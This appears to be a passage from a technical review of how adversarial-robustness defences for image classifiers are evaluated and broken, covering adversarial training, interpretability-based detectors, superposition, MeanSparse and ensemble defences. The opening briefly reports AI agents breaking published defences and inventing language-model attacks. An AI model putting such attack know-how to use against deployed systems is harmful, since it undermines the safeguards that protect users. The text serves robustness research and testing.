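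To build the benchmark, Carlini and colleagues searched more than 600,000 papers and found 211 with suitably varied defences and public code. They could run the defences from only 46 of those papers, which gave 51 implementations. Most of the others failed because of outdated software or missing instructions. They added 24 defences from a self-study course, whose code was written to be easy to analyse.

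The strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the defences in the course exercises but only 37% of those in real research code. Success on the exercises poorly predicted success on real code. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Opus 4 broke similar shares of the exercises, 75% and 79%, but broke 13% and 30% of the defences in real code.

A defence that survived these agents may still be easy for an expert to break. A successful attack in the benchmark also does not always refute the paper that proposed the defence, because Carlini and colleagues may have used a simplified version of the defence or poor settings.

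The published scores only cover models up to 2025, and newer models probably do better. In a related task, *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents invented language-model attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that defences for language models are generally harder to test because harmful output is difficult to define and attackers usually have no fixed perturbation budget.

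### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training has withstood this kind of scrutiny better than most defences, so its results are the natural standard for a new one. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training minimises the average loss after an attacker has done their worst:

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ε} L(x + δ, y; θ) ].

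The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. In practice, the developer repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Attack each image with PGD, using the network's current weights.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, keeping the original labels.
4. Adjust the weights to lower that loss.

Adversarial training has to rerun the attack for each batch because the weights keep changing. If the attack takes seven PGD steps, each update needs eight forward and backward passes instead of one, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation.

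PGD only approximates the inner maximum, and adversarial training can fail if the approximation is poor. Carlini and colleagues warn that training against a weak one-step attack can teach a network to mask its gradients, so that it resists that attack but remains vulnerable to others. One of the two adversarial training methods from 2018 combined one-step attacks with stored examples from another network. It kept about 16% accuracy at a budget of 0.015, while training against PGD gave more than 70%.

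Mądry and colleagues trained a network with PGD and measured 45.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under twenty PGD steps. Three years later, their released network still had 44.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, which lowered the reported accuracy of another CIFAR-10 defence by 40 points.

### Why robustness costs clean accuracy

A simple linear example shows why adversarial training might lower clean accuracy. Suppose one input is either +1 or −1 and points to the correct class 95% of the time. Another 100 inputs each favour the correct class by only 0.05 on average, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.1. Their sum favours the correct class by 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, so a classifier that uses the sum is almost always right.

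An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.1 can move that sum by 10, from about 5 to about −5, and make the classifier almost always wrong. The same budget can't change the sign of the strong input, so a classifier that uses only that input has 95% clean and robust accuracy. Adversarial training favours this second classifier, even though it makes more mistakes than the first on unmodified inputs.

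### The scores to beat

Papers on robust networks usually report clean and robust accuracy but not how well an ordinary network does. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) added this comparison for 186 networks from RobustBench. The table shows the most robust network in each setting. The last column is the average difference in clean accuracy, in percentage points, between all the robust networks in that setting and ordinary networks of the same or similar architecture.

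| Data and budget | Robust networks | Clean accuracy of the most robust | Robust accuracy of the most robust | Clean accuracy of the best ordinary network | Average difference for similar architectures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% | −7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.5% | −3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% | −17.5 |
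| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 78.8% | 62.12% | 91.0% | −8.5 |

All four leaders use MeanSparse, which modifies a network after training. The CIFAR-10 leader at 8/255 misclassifies 6.4% of unmodified images, about thirteen times as many as the best ordinary network. AutoAttack makes it misclassify about a fifth of the images it had classified correctly, which leaves a robust accuracy of about 75%. This is much better than the 44% of Mądry and colleagues' network, but an attacker still succeeds on many images with changes that people can barely see.

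The comparison with the best ordinary network overstates the cost of adversarial training, because that network may have a better architecture. The last column is fairer but less certain. Bunzel found exact matches for only 90 of the 186 networks and used a related architecture for another 94. For instance, the leader in the L2 setting appears to be slightly more accurate than its ordinary counterpart, but that counterpart is a different network, WideResNet-40-8 in place of WideResNet-70-16. Using only exact matches reduces the average difference on CIFAR-100 from 17.5 points to 14.0. (Some of the paper's figure captions contradict its tables. One says that no robust CIFAR-10 network exceeds 64% clean accuracy.)

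In July 2026, Bunzel reported that the newest network in RobustBench dated from 2024. The score to beat in that ranking is therefore 75.28%, but someone may have done better since without submitting the result. Anyone claiming a new record should also search recent papers and run the same attacks on the strongest networks they find.

These scores apply only to the stated kind of perturbation. Croce and colleagues report that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified 74.4% of images correctly when heavy artificial fog was added, while three networks trained to resist L-infinity attacks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Adversarial training does help on average across the wider set of corruptions that includes fog, but a high score in the table does not guarantee robustness to any particular corruption.

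### Making a fair comparison

A new defence can beat an older score just by using more data or a larger network. Croce and colleagues' ranking includes two versions of an adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16. Extra training data raised its robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87%. In another case, the developers trained networks of different sizes with generated images. A small ResNet-18 reached 58.50%, while a WideResNet-70-16 reached 66.10%. Each change added about eight points, more than the gains claimed for many new defences.

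The most useful comparison is therefore with an adversarially trained network that has the same architecture, training data and budget but lacks the new component. The tester should run AutoAttack and an adaptive attack on both networks and report both clean and robust accuracy. This comparison would have shown the weakness of thermometer encoding, which scored 30%, while the same kind of training without it gave about 50%.

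## Defences that rely on interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of a trained network respond to. A defender might use their methods to inspect a network as it classifies an image, and reject the image if the network seems to classify it for the wrong reasons. A developer might train a network that people can interpret, hoping that it will also be hard to fool. Or they might find the features that make a network fragile and remove them. Each of these defences needs its own evidence, because a detector could protect a network that is still fragile, and an interpretable network could still be easy to fool.

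### A detector built on eyes, noses and mouths

Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, built a detector called AmI for VGG-Face, a network that recognises people from photographs. They reasoned that the network should identify a person by features that people can see, such as the eyes and nose. An adversarial perturbation barely changes these features, so they concluded that the wrong answer must come from other parts of the network.

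"Attacks Meet Interpretability" used ten photographs and two tests to find the neurons for an attribute such as the nose. In the first test, other people's noses were pasted onto a face, and a neuron passed if it changed by more than the median for its layer. In the second, the original nose was pasted onto other faces, and a neuron passed if it changed by no more than the median. The paper calls neurons that passed both tests "witnesses". Each layer has between 64 and 4,096 neurons, but fewer than 20 were witnesses for any one attribute.

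AmI runs the original network alongside an altered copy. In the copy, a witness with value v becomes

v′ = 1.15v + (1 − exp(−(v − min)/(βσ)))v, with β = 60,

where σ is the standard deviation of the witnesses' values in the same layer and min is the smallest value. The copy shrinks other neurons whose values are above the witnesses' average. In pooling layers, it also crops the edges of these neurons' activation maps and stretches the rest back to full size. If the two networks name different people, AmI rejects the image.

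Across seven kinds of attack, AmI caught an average of 94% of adversarial images. It wrongly rejected 9.91% of ordinary photographs.

The witnesses seem to track the attributes. On one set of faces, a small classifier that used only their values could tell whether a photograph contained a given attribute 93.5% to 99% of the time. It is less clear that the witnesses were responsible for catching the attacks. When Tao and colleagues strengthened the witnesses but left the other neurons unchanged, AmI caught 8% of the images from one attack that adds a small patch. When they weakened and cropped the other neurons but left the witnesses unchanged, it caught 94%. Leaving out the witnesses for any one attribute usually changed the detection rates by less than five percentage points, but it raised the false alarm rate to between 18% and 27%.

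This suggests that the witnesses mainly help the altered network keep recognising ordinary faces, while the attacks are detected because the other neurons are disrupted. Many adversarial images lie just past a decision boundary, so almost any disturbance might change the network's output. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen neurons would show whether the attributes matter.

### The re-tests of AmI

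The abstract of *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) is the single word "No." The paper that proposed AmI had not stated a threat model, so Carlini asked its authors for one. They gave an L-infinity budget of 0.01, about a third of the usual limit.

Carlini computed the attacks on the original network alone. Each attempt aimed at a randomly chosen wrong identity and produced an example that the network misclassified with high confidence. The attack succeeded if the detector's altered copy of the network gave the same wrong answer; otherwise, Carlini tried again. Every attack eventually succeeded, after a median of 25 attempts. The detector caught 0% of the final adversarial images, though it rejected 9.9% of ordinary photographs.

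The two sets of results may be consistent. If every attempt had the same chance of passing, a median of 25 would mean that AmI rejected about 97% of attempts. Tao and colleagues reported detection rates of 97% and 100% for the L-infinity version of the Carlini–Wagner attack. But an attacker who has the detector can discard failed attempts before submitting anything, so a detection rate based on one attempt per image doesn't show whether the attacker can find an image that passes.

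In *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023) objected that Carlini had considered only missed attacks, not false alarms, and had left the parameter β at its default of 60. When they lowered β to 5, AmI caught the examples that had got through. The first objection does not support AmI's claim of robustness, because an attack that always gets through refutes that claim whatever the rate of false alarms.

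Later results undermine the second objection. In *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, Ma and Ye (2025) again caught the evading examples, three in this case, by setting β to 5. But at that setting AmI flagged 4,948 of the 5,385 inputs that had not fooled the original network (about 92%). These inputs were failed attacks, so the rate for untouched photographs could differ. Still, a detector that rejected every image would also have caught the three examples. Lowering β changes the altered copy much more. A witness three standard deviations above the minimum grows by about 20% when β is 60 and about 60% when β is 5. Ma and Ye did not design a new attack against the retuned detector.

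They also had trouble reproducing AmI's original results. At the default setting, it caught 19% and 40% of the images in two patch attacks, compared with the reported 97% and 98%. Ma and Ye could match the published rates only by tuning β to the attack, with values from 8 to 19, which a defender can't do without knowing the attack in advance.

### Looking for attacks with sparse autoencoders

AmI uses attributes that its developers chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead learns its own features by reconstructing a layer's activations from a few directions at a time out of a large dictionary. A defender could pass the activations through the autoencoder and hope that the reconstruction leaves out the attack's effect.

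Stevinson and colleagues tried something close to this, although their aim was to check whether autoencoders were suitable for studying attacks, not to propose a defence. They used a CLIP vision transformer and autoencoders with 49,152 features for a layer of 768 dimensions. They tested ImageNet photographs that the transformer classified correctly until an attack with an L-infinity budget of 0.02 (about 5/255) changed the answer. Inserting an autoencoder at layer 2, 5 or 8 restored the correct answer for only 1% to 2% of the attacked images. Inserting one at layer 11 restored it for 11%, but lowered accuracy on the unmodified images from 100% to 86%. They appear to have computed the attacks without the autoencoder in place, so an attacker who included it would probably do better.

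A defender could instead count the active features. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet18, a convolutional network, and found that adversarial images activated more features than clean ones. In the last stage, clean images activated 126 features on average and PGD examples activated 351. The standard errors imply standard deviations of about 21 for clean images and 36 for PGD examples, so a threshold of 200 would separate nearly all of them.

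The same threshold would miss nearly all the FGSM examples, which activated an average of 128 features in that stage. It would also be easy to target. An attacker could maximise

L(x + δ, y) − c · Σⱼ aⱼ(x + δ),

where aⱼ is the activation of the autoencoder's j-th feature and c sets how strongly the attack avoids activating features. The sum stands in for the count, which has no useful gradient. A detector of this kind needs to survive such an adaptive attack, with several values of c, before its detection rate means much.

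The same applies to networks with a concept layer, which compute each class score from scores for named properties, such as "striped" or "has wings". Pearce and colleagues note that such designs typically need labelled examples of the concepts and lose some accuracy. The names help a person check how the network reached its answer, but an attacker can still compute the gradient of a concept's score with respect to the pixels. If the attack raises the "striped" score for an image without stripes, the explanation will still be readable, but it will be wrong.

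### Does readability make a network robust?

The bilinear networks of Pearce and colleagues show that a network can be interpretable and still easy to attack. Training them with noisy images made their top eigenvectors look more like digits, and stronger noise left fewer large eigenvalues, so there were fewer eigenvectors to interpret. Adversarial masks built from the interpretable eigenvectors still worked on a noise-trained network.

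This refutes the claim that readability is enough for robustness, but it doesn't test the weaker claim that readability helps, because the paper gives no accuracies under attack for the networks trained with and without noise. Even if the noise-trained networks were harder to fool, the noise could have caused both the robustness and the readability. A fairer test would make networks more readable without using noise or adversarial examples, then compare them under the same gradient attack.

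The linear classifier of Fawzi and colleagues, which sorts images by their total brightness, is a clearer counterexample. Its gradient is the same at every pixel and what it measures is obvious, yet a tiny change to an image makes it misclassify the image.

Robustness and readability are associated. Gorton and Lewis cite earlier work showing that adversarially trained networks have more readable gradients, as do Stevinson and colleagues. In an ordinary network, the gradient with respect to the pixels usually looks like noise, whereas in an adversarially trained one it tends to follow recognisable shapes. Tsilivis and Kempe found a similar pattern within single models when they split the predictions of neural tangent kernels into features. One of the most robust features seemed to follow an image's dominant colour, and another its horizontal edges, while many of the fragile but useful features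 looked random.

The evidence from these networks shows that adversarial training, which is meant to make a network robust, also makes its gradients readable. The earlier linear example suggests why. There, adversarial training makes the classifier rely on the single strong input instead of the 100 weak ones, so its gradient is confined to the strong input rather than spread over the weak ones. If the patterns that survive small perturbations are mostly ones that people can see, the gradient will become readable even if nobody aims for that.

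A readable gradient shows which pixels matter, but not how much an attacker must change them. The brightness classifier fails because a small change is enough to fool it, and inspecting the gradient's pattern would not reveal this. Testers should still measure robust accuracy when gradients are readable.

### Keeping only the robust features

If a network uses both robust and fragile features, a developer might keep the first and delete the second. This is hard to do in an ordinary network, where the features are not listed anywhere. In a kernel model, it is straightforward. Tsilivis and Kempe wrote the prediction as a sum with one term for each eigenvector vᵢ of the kernel's table of similarities:

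f(x) = Σᵢ f⁽ⁱ⁾(x), where f⁽ⁱ⁾(x) = λᵢ⁻¹ Θ(x, X) vᵢvᵢᵀY.

Here Θ(x, X) lists the similarities between the image and every training image, λᵢ is the eigenvalue, and Y holds the training labels. Each term can act as a classifier by itself. The researchers attacked each term with FGSM, ranked the terms by accuracy under attack, and built new models from the most robust term, the two most robust terms, and so on. They then attacked the new models with FGSM and ten-step PGD.

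On all ten MNIST digits, with a budget of 0.3, no model in the series was both usefully accurate and robust. On the easier task of telling cars from planes in CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, keeping some of the features gave some robustness, which was highest when an intermediate number of features was kept. Tsilivis and Kempe conclude that the robust features of ordinary models are unlikely to be enough by themselves to make a model robust, at least for the models they tested.

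One possible reason is that features that are each robust on many images can add up to a classifier that is robust on few. Suppose three features contribute 1, 1 and −1.2 to the score for the correct class, and one perturbation can lower each contribution by 0.8. Under attack, the first two features each still give the right answer, with a score of 0.2. The sum gives the right answer on the clean image, with a score of 0.8, but the wrong answer under attack, with a score of −1.6.

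Another possible reason is that ordinarily trained models never learn some of the features that a robust classifier needs. Tsilivis and Kempe compared how the kernel of a convolutional network changed during ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training moved the kernel further from where it started, mostly in the first few epochs. The 20 largest eigenvalues, which in fixed kernels tend to belong to robust features, also made up a larger share of the total than after ordinary training. The researchers infer that a network learns new robust features during adversarial training and also relies more on robust features. Deleting features from an ordinarily trained model can only make it rely more on the robust features it already has.

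### Removing superposition

If attacks exploit the overlaps that superposition creates, removing the overlaps should remove the adversarial examples. In a synthetic task used by Stevinson and colleagues, a network with as many dimensions as classes learned directions at right angles to each other, without overlap, and all 1,000 attempts to attack it failed. An attacker can change this network's answer only by changing which class actually has the most evidence, which makes the new answer correct.

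The researchers also varied the number of classes and dimensions. These are the robust accuracies at a budget of 0.2:

| Network | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Within each row, the number of classes rises along with the overlap, so a harder task could explain part of the fall in robust accuracy. Comparing the two rows supports the explanation based on overlap, because robust accuracy was 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions but 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions.

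In another test, the researchers forced one class's direction to stay at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then had no effect on that class's inputs.

The same remedy did not work on image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues widened the layer before the output of their CIFAR-10 vision transformers from 2 dimensions to 10, one for each class. The average overlap between class vectors fell from 0.61 to 0.12, and clean accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1%. But robust accuracy at a budget of 2/255 rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Of the images that the network classified correctly without an attack, the share it still classified correctly under attack fell from about 20% to about 15%.

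Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that a lack of capacity does not fully explain the vulnerability. Accuracy on images with ordinary corruptions such as blur rose along with clean accuracy, from 50.2% to 77.2%, while accuracy under attack stayed low. That argument is reasonable, but the figures also show that removing most of the overlap between class vectors is not a defence. Earlier layers may still hold many overlapping features that an attacker can use. The experiment is therefore evidence against superposition in the final layer being the main cause of vulnerability in these networks, but not evidence against superposition in general being the cause.

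A developer could also increase superposition by accident. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that stronger weight decay could make networks more vulnerable. In their transformers, it made attacks follow the overlaps between classes more closely, but they do not report a fall in robust accuracy as weight decay rises.

### Is superposition the main cause?

Gorton and Lewis make the strongest case that superposition might make networks easier to attack. In their toy networks, they controlled superposition through the training data. The less often each feature was present, the more features the network stored per dimension and, in general, the easier it was to attack. Changing the data could affect vulnerability in other ways, but they argue that sparser inputs by themselves should make attacks harder, because fewer ReLUs are active.

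To measure how robustness affects superposition, they then trained new networks on an equal mix of clean and adversarial examples, limiting the L2 norm of each perturbation to 10% of the input's. At a given sparsity, these networks stored fewer features per dimension than the ordinary ones and were harder to attack. In one comparison, the average overlap between different features was twice as large in the ordinary network as in the robust one. Changing either robustness or superposition therefore changed the other in these toy networks.

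The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are easier to attack than others. This agrees with Stevinson and colleagues' finding that networks with the same number of dimensions can have different weaknesses.

For ResNet18, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether changing robustness changes superposition, not the reverse. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of an ordinary network and of networks that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet at L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. The more robust the network, the more accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct its activations with the same number of active features. They treat this as a sign of less superposition, because a layer that stores more features, with more overlap, should be harder to reconstruct.

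Gorton and Lewis write that they have no hypothesis for another change that would make the activations easier to rebuild. Adversarial training may make a network discard information, leaving activations that vary in fewer directions. These would be easier for an autoencoder to rebuild whether or not the remaining features overlap. The overlap could even increase, as it seems to when weight decay reduces the number of dimensions in a transformer. Gorton and Lewis rescaled each network's activations before training the autoencoders, but rescaling would not remove a difference in the number of directions.

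Superposition would also explain several facts about adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis suggest that perturbations look like noise because they slightly activate many unrelated features that overlap with the one under attack. Adversarial training would reduce accuracy on clean inputs because a network with less overlap can represent fewer features. Adversarial training would also make networks easier to interpret because each neuron could then stand for a single feature. These explanations fit together well, but the facts were already known, so explaining them is weaker evidence for superposition than a successful experiment.

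Gorton and Lewis say they cannot estimate how much superposition contributes to adversarial vulnerability in real networks, and that their results are compatible with several causes. Stevinson and colleagues say superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. An attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest change to the input, so superposition may be the main weakness in networks with little capacity and matter less elsewhere.

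The logistic regression that Goodfellow and colleagues trained to tell 3s from 7s supports this caution. It was easy to fool even though it had no hidden layer that could store overlapping features.

If superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples in large networks, Gorton and Lewis expect that making a network robust would unavoidably reduce the number of features it can store. They knew of no method for controlling superposition directly in a real network. The robust ResNet18 networks had all gone through adversarial training, so the experiment does not provide an alternative defence.

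## Defences that rely on architecture

Attacks may succeed less often after a developer adds an unusual layer to a network or combines its layers in a new way. The design may remove adversarial examples, or it may only mask gradients. The developer may also have used adversarial training, which would have raised robust accuracy anyway. A tester can separate these explanations by training the same network with and without the change, then attacking each version with an attack adapted to it.

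### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere", which doesn't need adversarial training. It makes several copies of an image, shrinks each to a different resolution, adds random noise, enlarges it to full size and adds more noise. The released code also makes other random changes, for instance to contrast and colour. A convolutional network takes the stack of copies as its input.

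The defence then takes predictions from several depths of the network. At each chosen layer, a linear classifier turns the activations into logits. A rule called CrossMax combines them:

1. Within each layer, subtract the largest logit from all the logits, so that the layer's preferred class scores 0.
2. For each class, subtract its largest score across the layers.
3. For each class, sort its scores across the layers and output the k-th highest. The released code uses the third highest.

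Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, explain why the defence looked promising. Its developers reported robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. Its gradients were also interpretable, in that an attack that started from a blank image and raised the score for "cat" produced cat-like features. This suggested that gradient attacks could make progress against the defence.

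### Why the ensemble masks gradients

This example shows how CrossMax can mislead an attacker. Suppose there are three layers and two classes, and the rule outputs each class's second-highest score. The layers' logits for the correct and wrong classes are (5, 2), (4, 3) and (9, 1). After the first step these become (0, −3), (0, −1) and (0, −8). After the second, the correct class scores 0 in every layer and the wrong class scores −2, 0 and −7. The outputs are 0 and −2, so the correct class leads by 2.

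To change the answer, the attacker has to make at least two of the three layers score the wrong class above the correct one. Suppose a perturbation raises the wrong logit in the middle layer from 3 to 3.5. This brings the attacker closer to that goal, but the wrong class now scores −2.5, 0 and −7.5, so the correct class leads by 2.5. Following the gradient would therefore lower the wrong logit in the middle layer, and the gradient is zero for the last layer's logits. If the network averaged the logits instead, following the gradient would raise the wrong logit in all three layers.

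The random changes to the image also create very large spikes in the loss around it, which make it hard for a gradient attack to find a consistent direction. Zhang and colleagues found these spikes when they plotted the loss. Fixing the random choices made the loss surface much smoother. Averaging over many random choices also smoothed it, although small spikes remained.

They also used a test that Zimmermann and others designed to check whether an attack is strong enough. The tester replaces the network's final layer with one that guarantees an adversarial example near every image, then runs the attack. If the attack doesn't find one, it is too weak. The attack from the defence's original evaluation passed only 60% of the time.

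### How standard attacks broke it

Zhang and colleagues used the released code to train the defence with a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet. They then attacked 100 test images from each dataset, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Their main change was to compute the attack on a version of the network that averaged the layers' logits, then transfer the images to the real defence. They also averaged gradients over the random choices, took more steps and replaced cross-entropy with a margin-based loss. The table shows the remaining accuracy in per cent.

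| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| PGD on the averaging version, transferred | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| The same, averaged over random choices | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| The same, with further tuning and the margin loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Best results of this attack and an adapted Auto-PGD | 10.9 | 13.6 |

Robust accuracy fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. The final figures come from only 100 images, so their sampling error is about three percentage points, which is small compared with the falls. For comparison, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network had 44% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at the same budget.

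Most of the apparent robustness came from masked gradients. The architecture may account for some of the remaining 11%, but a better attack could lower that figure too. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test the larger or adversarially trained versions of the defence because the developers had not released them.

The result is also further evidence, this time from a real image classifier, that readable gradients don't guarantee robustness. Zhang and colleagues point to an earlier defence, ME-Net, that had readable gradients but little robustness under adaptive attacks.

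### A bug in the attack

An earlier version of this re-test had a bug. The attack ran in several stages, and the code measured the perturbation budget from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. After ten stages, a pixel could have moved by 80/255, almost a third of its full range. Zhang and colleagues say the perturbations were ten times larger than the limit. Fort, one of the defence's developers, found the bug, and the corrected attack gave the results above.

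A faulty attack can therefore make a defence look weaker than it is, and a failing attack can make it look stronger. For the corrected attack, Zhang and colleagues saved the final adversarial images to disk and used a separate script to evaluate them against the original defence and data. That script should also check the largest difference between each attacked image and its original.

Only the finished image has to stay within the budget. The adapted Auto-PGD attack searches up to three times the budget for the first 30% of its steps, up to twice the budget for the next 30%, and within the budget for the rest. This is legitimate, but returning an image from an early step would be the same kind of error.

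### MeanSparse and its adaptive test

MeanSparse starts with a network that has already gone through adversarial training. Amini and others proposed it in 2024, and it changes the network without retraining it. For each feature, it uses the average value μ and a threshold T:

- If the feature's value is within T of μ, replace it with μ.
- Otherwise, leave it unchanged.

MeanSparse is based on the idea that small deviations from a feature's average matter little for classifying ordinary images but can carry an adversarial perturbation through the network. Suppose a feature has an average of 2 and a threshold of 0.3. An attack that moves the feature from 2.10 to 2.25 has no effect, because MeanSparse outputs 2 in both cases. But MeanSparse can amplify a change that crosses the threshold. If an attack moves the feature from 2.25 to 2.35, the output rises from 2 to 2.35, so a change of 0.10 becomes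 a change of 0.35.

The derivative is zero whenever a feature stays inside the threshold, so the gradient gives an ordinary attack no direction to move it in. An attacker can solve this with Athalye and colleagues' BPDA method, in this case by replacing the derivative with 1 on the backward pass.

RobustBench now lists the results of Auto-PGD attacks that use BPDA against MeanSparse. The table compares these results with the lowest known robust accuracy of the same networks without MeanSparse, at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

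| Network and data | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse seemed to add between 1.0 and 2.1 percentage points. Under the adaptive attack, all three networks scored lower with MeanSparse than without it. These scores are upper bounds, so they don't prove that MeanSparse makes a network less robust, but they remove the evidence that it helps. Nearly all of the remaining robustness probably comes from the original adversarial training.

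The adaptive tests also lower the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Bunzel gives it as 75.28% in July 2026, but after those tests the best network in RobustBench is the plain WideResNet-94-16, at 73.71%. The leading ImageNet and L2 networks in Bunzel's comparison also use MeanSparse, so they need the same tests.

Other additions to networks have had similar results. One defence added a neural ordinary differential equation, which treats part of the network as a process evolving over time, to an adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16. Its robust accuracy was 71.28% under AutoAttack, but adding attacks transferred from the original network lowered this to 64.20%, below the original network's 66.56%. Another design, k-winners-take-all, sets all but the most active units in each layer to zero. Its robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when testers combined one gradient attack with 30 restarts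 of Square Attack.

### Adding noise and filtering the image

Noise and filters can also make an attack fail for different reasons. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) add random noise to each image and then smooth it with a bilateral filter. This filter averages each pixel with its neighbours but gives more weight to those with similar values, so it preserves sharp edges.

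They argue that the two operations protect against different arrangements of adversarial examples, so each can fail where the other works. Noise helps when the adversarial examples lie in thin filaments, because a random movement is likely to take the image out of the filament. An idealised filter helps when the adversarial examples lie far from the original image, because it pulls the changed image back.

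Their experiments separate some of the real gain from gradient masking. They trained an EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples, then attacked it at an L-infinity budget of 0.03, with and without averaging over the random noise.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Ordinary L-infinity attack | Attack averaged over noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 74.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
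| Filter only | 69.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Noise only | 68.5% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| Noise, then filter | 67.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% |

Averaging over the noise removes about half of the apparent robustness. Combining noise and filtering still works better than either alone, and the gain is larger than the sum of the separate gains. Applying the filter before the noise works less well, giving 15.1% accuracy under the averaged attack.

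The results are similar when the networks also go through adversarial training. A WideResNet-28-4 had a robust accuracy of 58.28% under AutoAttack. Adding noise and filters raised this to 67.24%, but a version of AutoAttack that averaged over the noise lowered it to 62.36%. The design may therefore add about four percentage points rather than nine.

Even that smaller gain depends on how well the attack handles the filters. The network applies 10 filters during training and 50 when classifying, so an ordinary attack has to backpropagate through all 50. A tester should also try replacing the filters with the identity function on the backward pass, and transferring attacks from a copy of the network without the filters. If neither lowers the score much, the remaining gain will be more convincing.

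### Convolutional networks and transformers

Some researchers have studied whether a network's overall design, rather than an added component, can make it robust. Early studies often reported that vision transformers were harder to fool than convolutional networks, but *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) notes that many compared large, heavily pretrained transformers with smaller convolutional networks. When researchers controlled the training conditions, convolutional networks matched or outperformed transformers against PGD. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) cites a 2021 study that found no inherent advantage for transformers when both types were trained the same way.

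Two studies from 2025 reach different conclusions about which design is better after adversarial training. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues compare a vision transformer, ViT-B/2, with a convolutional network, WideResNet-70-16, on CIFAR-10. Both trained for 2,000 epochs (passes through the training data) with 50 million generated images. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the transformer kept 71.31% accuracy and the convolutional network 70.69%.

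The difference of 0.62 points is only about 62 images in a test set of 10,000. The two models were also trained with different optimisers, Lion for the transformer and stochastic gradient descent for the WideResNet. To check whether this explained the result, Wu and colleagues trained a smaller WideResNet with Lion, and its robust accuracy rose only from 67.31% to 67.42%. The transformer did badly with stochastic gradient descent, so training both designs with identical settings would also have been unfair.

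Wu and colleagues' highest score, 74.97%, came from a larger transformer trained for 10,000 epochs. This is above the best score in RobustBench after the adaptive tests. The same transformer scored 72.17% at 2,000 epochs, so the higher score doesn't show that transformers have a four-point advantage under equal training.

In contrast, convolutional networks performed best in *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), which compares 40 pretrained networks with 5 to 90 million parameters. The researchers fine-tuned each network on six small datasets with two kinds of adversarial training, then tested it on clean images, three kinds of norm-limited attack and common corruptions such as blur. When they trained all the weights for 50 epochs, a convolutional network ranked first on every dataset.

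ConvNeXt-Base, pretrained on a large collection of labelled images, performed best overall. The researchers gave the networks similar amounts of computation for tuning rather than an equal number of trials, which could have disadvantaged designs that need more computation to train. They also caution that transformers might do better at larger sizes.

The amount of training data could explain much of the disagreement. Wu and colleagues gave their transformers millions of generated images, while the fine-tuning study deliberately used small datasets. Wu and colleagues also trained ViT-B/2 for 1,000 epochs on different mixtures of real and generated images. Its accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack was 56.85% when it was trained only on the original CIFAR-10 images and 73.77% when 90% of the training images were generated. Changing the data therefore had a much larger effect than replacing a WideResNet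 with a transformer.

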